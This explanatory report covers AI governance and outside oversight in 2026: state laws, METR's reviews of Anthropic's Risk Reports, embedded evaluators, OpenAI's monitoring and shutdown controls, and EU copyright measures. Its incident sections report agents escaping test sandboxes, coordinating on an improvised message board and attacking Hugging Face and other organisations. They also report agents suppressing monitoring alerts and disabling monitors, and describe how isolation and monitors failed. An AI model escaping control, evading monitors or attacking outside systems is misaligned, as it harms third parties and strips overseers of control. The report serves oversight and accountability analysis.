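President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on AI safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

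The accord could acquire some legal force indirectly. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had appointed an external auditor under the accord could be sued, as it could for any other false statement. But there would be nothing to sue over if the company simply left the accord and said so.

The accord fits the administration's preference for voluntary rules. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. He wanted one such standard instead of "50 discordant State ones". The order can't repeal a state law; the administration would have to persuade a court that federal law already overrides it, or persuade Congress to pass a law that does.

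States kept legislating after the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the Illinois law's audit requirement has no equivalent in California or New York. All three acts let a developer meet some state duties by following a federal standard that the state considers at least equivalent. In California and New York, this applies to incident reports. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

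SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. If Congress replaced the state acts with a weak national standard, American developers would lose the only laws that require them to comply with their own frameworks. European law would still apply to models they offer in Europe, and they would still be liable for deceiving customers or investors.

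## What outside reviewers can and cannot check

An attorney general who wants to enforce a safety framework must first learn that the company broke it. The company holds nearly all the evidence, including its unreleased models, test results, monitoring logs and records of who decided what. In 2026 outsiders saw much more of this evidence than before, mainly at Anthropic and through METR. The kind of check they made determined what they could tell the public.

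| Check | Access needed | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, preferably before release and without its filters | That the model can do at least what it did in the tests | What it could do with better tools or more attempts |
| Reviewing a risk argument | The unredacted argument and the data behind it | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence | Whether the company left evidence out |
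| Reviewing procedural compliance | Dated records, approvals and staff to question | Whether the company took the steps it promised | Whether those steps made anything safer |
| Auditing controls in operation | Live systems, their logs and permission to attack them | Whether a safeguard stopped the attacks the auditor tried | Whether it would stop others, or will still work next month |

Outsiders can test a model without the developer's help if anyone can download it, as METR has done with several DeepSeek and Qwen models. For Claude or GPT, a tester needs the developer's permission to see anything the public can't.

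Even with that permission, reviewers struggle to measure the best models, which are becoming too capable for the tests. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Its estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos was at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. An interval that wide does little to show whether a model is just below a threshold or well past it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are getting harder to measure. Reviewers therefore have to rely more on the company's own data about how fast its models improve and what its staff use them for.

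A procedural review needs less expertise. A reviewer could confirm from the files that Anthropic's chief executive approved a Risk Report without knowing enough about AI to judge whether he should have. Reviewers can also test controls while they operate. METR reports that its staff spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring of AI agents at Anthropic and another three doing the same at OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities at both.

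### When Anthropic must let reviewers in

Anthropic calls outside review of its Risk Reports an experiment, since there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Its rules for a compulsory review work as follows:

1. Anthropic concludes that the report covers a "highly capable" model, one that has crossed its threshold for automated research.
2. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust judges that the public version is "significantly redacted". This means that someone who read only that version couldn't meaningfully assess whether they agreed with its conclusions.
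3. Anthropic chooses a reviewer, in consultation with the board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewer must know how tests of AI can mislead, and must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. The organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. Nor can the people doing the review or their superiors, who also can't have relatives, romantic partners or housemates at the company.
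4. Anthropic sends the reviewer the report within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust. It can remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Several reviewers can divide up the sections, provided that at least one of them sees each section.
5. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses the information, the reasoning and the redactions, and recommends ways to reduce the risk. It must keep confidential information secret, but is otherwise free to publish criticism, including of how Anthropic handled the review.

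Anthropic can redact much more from the public version, including trade secrets, details of its training methods, private personal information and anything that could help someone cause harm. It must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly.

The main weakness is timing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board, so a reviewer who takes the full 30 days may be criticising a decision the company made more than a month earlier. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and may require this later. Even then, Anthropic would not have to follow the reviewer's advice.

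The first condition also meant that Anthropic didn't have to get outside review of either of its 2026 Risk Reports, because it hadn't yet concluded that any model had crossed the threshold. The reviews METR published were therefore voluntary. The declaration of 10 November should change this for the next report, because Anthropic's plan for that threshold includes outside review whether or not it redacts anything. However, the company could argue that the requirement applies only to models it hasn't built yet.

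Roughly once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. Anthropic says this review will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might catch a missing approval or a late report but wouldn't assess whether a filter worked. The policy doesn't commit Anthropic to publishing the result.

OpenAI promises less. Its Preparedness Framework says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" seek independent expert opinion, so OpenAI can comply without seeking any. In practice it has done more than this requires, for example by giving METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. The difference between what OpenAI promises and what it does matters most when a review would be inconvenient, because OpenAI can skip the review without breaking a promise.

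### METR's reviews in early 2026

The practice began in October 2025, when METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the models themselves that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR thought this process came closer to the scrutiny it wanted for developers' claims, but warned that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

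In March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6, again using an unredacted copy and other private material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places. Because Anthropic had revised the report, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February and March versions.

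METR was much more critical two months later, when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report (METR, 2026). It agreed that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and questionable framing, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could dangerously speed up research before it could replace the researchers.

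METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. This evidence emerged after the release, so it could not have justified the decision to release the model. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report, and published a second review to cover the changes.

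### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering February to July in 186 pages. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low". It also raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic was less confident in it because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

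The gap in the classifiers shows the limits of reviewing a written argument. Anthropic didn't know about the gap, so even the unredacted February report couldn't have revealed it, though an audit of the classifiers in operation might have. METR reviewed the August report's sections on misalignment and automated research, but no outside review of its weapons sections appears to have come out.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because Anthropic disclosed alarming information it didn't have to. His praise depends on the assumption that the company isn't "silently omitting the worst of it".

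The misalignment review was fairly light. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes, none of them to the conclusions. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

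METR investigated automated research in far more depth. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That comes to about 28 person-weeks. Mowshowitz quotes METR's summary of what it could see, which included:

- test scores for unreleased models;
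- data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and headcount;
- internal surveys of how much AI helped each team;
- records of the code that staff produced and of spending on AI agents;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

This access allowed METR to compare the private Risk Report with the public one. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

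The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it wasn't false, but it left out how uncertain the company was about a threshold that its policy treats as a turning point. Testing the public models could not have exposed the difference between the two versions.

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give others a roadmap and increase the risk that worried METR.

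His argument is reasonable, but it leaves the public taking METR's word instead of Anthropic's. Rodriguez notes that METR admits people have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. One way round this is to show the full evidence to people who can keep it confidential and act on it. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress should subpoena the evidence.

The reviews also came out slowly compared with AI development. METR published the first review 67 days after the Risk Report and the second after 83 days, while Anthropic's compulsory procedure allows 30 days. A more thorough investigation takes longer, and by the time it is finished the company may be using a stronger model.

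### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan called for placing independent evaluators in each company to verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine training processes as well as finished models. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work.

Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can ask it to remove some kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. METR can describe these removals in general terms and say whether it thinks they were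 justified.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator. Only METR is in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but, like METR, can publish without permission. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's consent to publish. Anthropic therefore keeps the most control over publication in a field where its own classifiers had a gap for eleven months. Some of that control is justified, because a detailed account of a weak biological filter could help someone get past it. But Anthropic could protect those details with narrow redactions, as it does with METR, and give up its veto over the rest.

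McCandlish says METR's November assessment began well before the embedded evaluator arrangement and is separate from it, so the assessment doesn't show how the new terms work. Those terms may force Anthropic to disclose more. In November, Anthropic redacted information that might speed up its rivals, and the categories it now lists for redaction don't obviously cover such information. The terms will be tested when METR first wants to publish something commercially sensitive in a report.

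OpenAI promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. It doesn't appear to have announced that any embedded evaluators have started.

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it had to meet the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. Anthropic's policy on reviewers excludes current partners and housemates but doesn't mention past ones or friends.

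METR's record is some evidence against the charge that it is too close to Anthropic. It found a miscounted survey answer, called the February evidence inadequate, and publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the August report shortly before the company sold its shares. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger, because METR can't delay a release and Anthropic could end the arrangement. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't dismiss those examiners.

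The objection that there are too few reviewers is also fair. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because keeping up with the documents would take most of their time. He would still rather have them there than not. They can do useful work if they choose a few important questions, as METR did with automated research, but the public shouldn't take their silence on other questions as evidence that there are no problems.

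### Audits required by law

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, so companies could no longer choose whether to let auditors in. This would be an improvement on the present arrangements. But if the auditors only check whether a developer follows its own framework, the audits will be a compulsory version of Anthropic's procedural review.

A more demanding audit needs an agreed standard for what counts as a sufficient argument that an AI model is safe, and none exists. Financial auditors, by contrast, can check a company's accounts against accounting rules. METR organises its reviews under some of the headings in Anthropic's policy, such as adequacy of information and analytical rigour. Shared headings make reviews easier to compare, but they don't define how much risk is acceptable.

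As introduced in 2025, California's Senate Bill 813 would have let the state's Attorney General approve private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would have been voluntary, and certified developers would have received some protection from lawsuits over harm their models caused. Certifiers could have updated their standards faster than a legislature could. But they would also have competed for developers' business, giving developers a strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier unless the Attorney General was quick to withdraw approval from lax ones.

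Assembly Bill 1405 would have required auditors to register with a state agency, let people report auditors' misconduct, and restricted conflicts of interest. Rules like these would address part of Gyges's complaint, though they would not settle what an auditor should look for. The two bills complement each other to some extent, since a standard is of little use if the auditors applying it can be corrupted.

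The companies that signed the White House Accord also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but they can choose their own.

### Money, access and the choice of evidence

METR avoids the most familiar conflict of interest by refusing payment for risk assessments. Donations fund it, and in August it reported commitments of about $71 million over six months. It does accept free access and tokens (credit for running models) from developers. Commercial auditors will need to charge for their work, and under the Illinois law the developer will presumably pay them.

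Although METR refuses the companies' money, it isn't fully independent of them, because they control the access it needs for this work. A company might not invite it back after a harsh report. METR has also advised developers on writing their frameworks, so it sometimes evaluates policies it helped to shape. There is no evidence that its need for access or its advisory work has softened its conclusions, and its November findings suggest that neither has. But other organisations hoping for the same access may be more cautious.

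METR would also struggle to hand the work to someone else, because reviewers need to understand how a capable model might mislead its testers, and frontier developers want to hire people with that knowledge. METR's money should help, but the same organisation already tests models, reviews risk arguments, attacks monitoring systems and supplies the embedded team. If its methods miss a problem, all of these checks may miss it.

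Wider access creates a security risk. Earlier in 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds unreleased test scores and training data from several developers would be a much more attractive target, so companies have a legitimate reason to limit what they share.

The company selects the evidence that reviewers see, and this is the hardest problem to fix. Even in the November assessment, the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld relevant information in a few cases. METR says its understanding of what might slow AI progress changed several times as it got more detailed data. A reviewer who had stopped earlier could have reached a different conclusion in good faith, and the information Anthropic withheld might have changed METR's view again.

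### Staff as another check

Employees can notice things that no reviewer thought to ask about. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the complaint, and one option is an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint is about that officer, it can go to a board member. The company promises to investigate, protect reporters from retaliation and update the board every quarter. When it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly, but telling the public is optional.

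Anthropic also relies on staff to spot misleading redactions. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report and can object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July, the policy entitled all regular-clearance staff to the full text. Anthropic narrowed access to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew, and the remaining staff now get a lightly redacted version.

The August report tested this system. At least 200 people could compare "not yet by a factor of 2" with the private admission that the true figure might exceed 2, yet the first known public objection came from METR. Some of those people may have objected internally, or thought the public wording fair. Speaking out would also have been difficult, because Anthropic's limits on non-disparagement agreements don't allow staff to publish confidential figures, and those who own shares would have had money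 at stake.

California's whistleblower protections give some employees a safer way to report problems, but talking to embedded evaluators may turn out to be easier. Anthropic is encouraging its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An engineer who noticed a gap in a filter could mention it in conversation, without filing a complaint or leaking a document, and METR would learn something that Anthropic had not chosen to show it.

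## How the described controls performed in the incidents of 2026

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework. The framework's table of security measures described model execution as "sandboxed, with restricted egress by default", meaning that models run in isolated virtual computers and normally can't connect to anything outside. Two days before publication, agents in one of OpenAI's training runs had reached the internet without permission, and some of its staff noticed at about that time. In July, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

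The sentence in the framework may have been true, because access was restricted by default, even though the agents found ways around the restriction. But readers couldn't know how well the restriction worked.

Other incidents came to light over the following months. The table asks the same four questions of each.

| Incident | Did a published framework cover this work? | State of the control | Who detected the failure? | Would outsiders have known anyway? |
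|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face, July | Partly | Isolation overcome, monitoring absent | Hugging Face, then OpenAI six days later | They knew of the attack but not its source |
| Anthropic: three organisations breached, from April | Partly | Misconfigured | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta and Google: cases involving an outside testing firm | Partly | Misconfigured, at least in Meta's case | Unclear | Unclear |
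| OpenAI: access to Australian government data, June | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI: model in training reaches an outside chatbot, September | Partly | Isolation misconfigured, monitoring worked | OpenAI, by its own account | Probably not |

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that got stuck rarely gave up. They shared notes on an improvised message board, where 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198, and then looked for answers on other companies' systems.

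An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Nobody had told either model to attack a real company. Around 700 agents took part over about two and a half days, according to a complaint by California's Attorney General summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

The dates show who found out what, and when:

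- **Late May:** An OpenAI team sees agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission.
- **5 July:** OpenAI's security staff open an incident after agents cause an internal service to fail. They fix some weaknesses and rebuild the service, but don't understand that agents have been using it to communicate. Cybersecurity tests then resume.
- **8 July:** Agents get back onto the internet.
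- **11 July:** They enter Hugging Face's production systems.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cuts off their access.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who is behind it.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation. By then, agents have administrator access to one of its research clusters.
- **20 July:** OpenAI connects its agents to the attack.
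- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its involvement.

Hugging Face noticed the agents and stopped the attack six days before OpenAI's own alert, although OpenAI was running the agents and had seen warning signs for almost two months. The blogger Dubach, who worked from Hugging Face's timeline, counts 17,613 recorded actions by the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having both missed signs and failed to act on them.

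OpenAI disclosed its role quickly once it had made the connection. Outsiders already knew about the attack, because Hugging Face had announced it and reported it to law enforcement (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might not have learned whose agents were responsible, since Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent had broken in but not which model powered it (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The ignored signals and the incomplete repair in early July would have been even harder to discover from outside.

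### Which controls failed

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks clearly covered this work. The Frontier Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but it never intended to release the model that led the attack. The framework's sentence about sandboxing is also in a row on insider threats, next to staff screening and training. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level. OpenAI first said in August that it couldn't rule out that level, and it was referring to a different model.

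The isolation was in place, and OpenAI says it had tested it, but the agents overcame it by combining previously unknown flaws. OpenAI also already had automated monitors that read its models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding, but not on these tests.

Several protections that customers get were missing too, including the standard instructions OpenAI gives its models and an automatic review of risky actions. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. Using ChatGPT's normal setup and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold, but the number of remaining attacks would depend on the starting rate. If agents attacked infrastructure in 10% of attempts, a hundredfold reduction would leave 0.1%, and one pass through the 898 tasks would still produce about one attack on average.

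OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this behaviour, so they should do well on a replay of that attack but may do worse on a different one.

The models' training against harmful behaviour worked only some of the time. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Another at first held back from running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but ran it after a fellow agent posted "GO". Developers can't rely on such refusals when hundreds of agents share what they find, because a few willing agents may be enough to carry out an attack.

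### Breaches at other organisations

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that a malicious software package made by Claude Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. The word "misconfigured" suggests that the barrier was set up wrongly from the start, although Infosecurity Magazine said Claude had escaped testing. A 
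wrongly set up barrier would explain how the models could reach real organisations but not fully why they attacked them, and Anthropic later walked back its claim that the models' goals weren't to blame.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for misaligned AI, but the plan for that threshold is mainly to report on the models, the monitoring and the level of risk. The policy does not specifically commit Anthropic to isolating models during tests. The public learned of the earliest tests at least three months after they took place.

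Meta and Google had similar cases involving an outside testing firm. In a headline, ITPro identifies the security company Irregular as the source of "misconfigurations" that led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. This points to a shared weakness that reading one company's framework would not reveal: several developers can depend on the same supplier. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework discusses outside testers mainly as a help in assessing risk, and doesn't explain how OpenAI checks that their test environments are secure.

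In June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites, according to California's complaint. The case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI admitted this at least three weeks later, and only after the Hugging Face attack was public. An organisation that doesn't know about a breach can't fix the vulnerability or warn anyone affected, so a delay of weeks is a failure in itself, even if the models did nothing further with the data.

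OpenAI has acknowledged to Californian officials more than 80 cases in which agents escaped its control during tests, according to the complaint. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Still, the named incidents seem to be a small part of the total, and nobody outside OpenAI could have counted the rest.

### What OpenAI changed

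*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, was OpenAI's first full account of its new controls. In it, OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had not covered all training and other work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and of any use of Astra with tools. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

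A warning should now lead to a shutdown in four steps:

1. Detectors examine the model's internal activity with every word or word fragment it produces, and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. These look at the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system has surfaced something worrying.
3. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.
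4. Once someone decides to stop, a system called Control Room cuts off the model's output within 35 seconds.

If everyone meets these targets, the model stops about an hour after the monitor detects a problem. The agents in July had roughly two days inside Hugging Face's production systems. But the hour starts at detection, which could come long after the agent began.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the last step as a central system that tracks and stops research work. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that each job has an identification number, and the software running the model checks whether that job still has permission before producing more output. A monitor can also request a stop. If Control Room fails, the model gets no permission. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reported in November that this last protection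 already applied to frontier research and would reach other research within days.

Control Room stops the model from producing output. That is probably the right place to put a switch that hundreds of different experiments must share, but it would not necessarily stop a program that an agent had already launched on someone else's server.

OpenAI's rule on internet access is much firmer than it was in May. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 23 October OpenAI said frontier models would no longer have internet access during training. The earlier wording, "restricted by default", left room for exceptions, but a single connection would break a rule of "no live internet".

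This followed the September incident, which a network configuration error had made possible. The incident was an early test of the new controls. Isolation failed again, about a month after OpenAI had described its redesign, but OpenAI says the monitor caught the model. The company stopped the run and resumed training on 1 October.

The internet ban doesn't help once OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that staff can then give the model wider access to the internet, internal messages, code and company systems, and that OpenAI relies more on alignment, other safeguards and live monitoring. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents in internal use had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The fast switch depends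 on those alerts, so it is of little use when they are suppressed.

OpenAI also estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework, so it could monitor less without breaking a published framework.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to connect each claim to its evidence, so that a reviewer can see which conclusions no longer hold if a claim is wrong. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use safety cases.

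OpenAI's planned assessment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, shows what such an argument might contain. Apollo will examine four claims about whether models secretly work against their developers:

- training did not encourage them to;
- demanding tests do not provoke it;
- they have not tried it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If models could hide their reasoning, finding no attempts might mean that the monitor had missed them. The discovery in October that agents could suppress alerts therefore matters even if none did so to cause harm.

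OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge as models improve, making their behaviour harder to predict. Six weeks later, OpenAI said every research job involving agents must be linked to an approved safety case.

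These statements are consistent only if the approved documents are less rigorous than the ones OpenAI ultimately wants. That may be reasonable, since researchers can't hold off until they have a perfect method. But OpenAI writes and approves the documents itself, so outsiders can learn little from the requirement alone about how good the arguments are.

### What outsiders have confirmed

Outsiders have confirmed much more about what went wrong than about the repairs. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from its own records. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, independently investigated the models' behaviour. OpenAI says it checked its account of events with external advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike.

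No outside organisation appears to have publicly confirmed that frontier training now runs without internet access, that monitoring covers everything OpenAI says it covers, that staff meet the alert times, or that Control Room takes 35 seconds.

More evidence should come from four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Apollo will examine whether the safeguards would detect a model working against its developers, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

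None of these assignments, as ITPro describes them, tests network isolation. That control failed in both July and September, and it is the one most likely to protect other companies if monitoring misses something.

The assessors also have less freedom than Altman promised when he spoke of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and none can read internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer who ignored a warning, or saw someone else ignore one, might not want the company to know they had talked to Apollo.

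OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless it can establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

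### Two readings of the same events

The favourable reading is that no control is perfect, and a good system finds, admits and repairs its failures. OpenAI published a detailed account that included several embarrassing facts, among them that staff had seen the warning signs in May. It brought in independent investigators and slowed its research to improve security. According to Business Today, Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, told reporters that researchers would have to wait as long as it took to bring their work up to the new requirements. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri calls the company's response "extensive and transparent" and says every major AI lab has identified the same problem.

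On a critical reading, the written controls were little more than assurances until an attack exposed their limits. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California alleges OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape while telling the public that its testing was under strict controls and constant oversight. No court has ruled on these claims, but OpenAI itself says that the monitors weren't running on the tests and that early signals should have led to a faster response, which supports part of the criticism.

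Disclosure and repair are good evidence that a company is willing to learn, but weaker evidence that its controls worked, since Hugging Face had to discover the attack and bear the consequences. Better evidence that controls work would be a developer catching its models before they harm anyone outside the company. OpenAI failed to do that in July. It seems to have succeeded in September, but the evidence comes from OpenAI, and the model had already reached the internet.

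In its May framework, OpenAI says it validates its security through attack exercises and outside assessments, and it says it had validated this particular sandbox. But in its tests, OpenAI did not anticipate hundreds of agents sharing discoveries and finding new flaws for days. If a framework says only that a company has tested a control, readers can't judge whether the test resembled the attack the control would later face.

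## What developers say they do to prevent copyright infringement

None of the main safety frameworks lists copyright infringement among its risks, and they do very little for authors who want to keep their books out of AI models. The only intellectual property they protect is the developer's own. For example, OpenAI counts training data among the "critical assets" it guards against theft, and Anthropic can redact its Risk Reports to protect its trade secrets.

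Companies describe their copyright controls in crawler instructions, customer contracts and the paperwork that European law requires. Suppose a novelist has published a book and posted three chapters on her website, and doesn't want any of it used in a model. A developer could protect her work when the developer acquires texts, crawls the web, reads opt-outs or removes duplicates. Later, it could train the model to refuse requests for her text, and it could filter the model's output or act on her complaint.

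### The copyright chapter of the EU's code

EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not expressly reserved their rights. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, including these opt-outs. The copyright chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) sets out five measures for meeting that duty.

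| Measure | What signatories promise | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Policy | Write, update and follow a single copyright policy, and assign responsibility for it | Whether to publish even a summary |
| 1.2 Lawful access | Don't let crawlers get around paywalls, and skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial infringers | Works the company obtains without crawling |
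| 1.3 Opt-outs | Obey robots.txt and other suitable machine-readable signals, and publish information about crawlers | Which other signals count |
| 1.4 Output | Use "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against infringing copies, and ban infringing uses | How well the safeguards must work |
| 1.5 Complaints | Name a contact, and act on well-supported complaints "within a reasonable time" | The deadline, and what the company must do if the author is right |

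A company that follows all five measures can still infringe copyright. Peukert and Castets-Renard state that following the code "does not constitute compliance" with EU copyright law, and that courts still decide whether a company complies.

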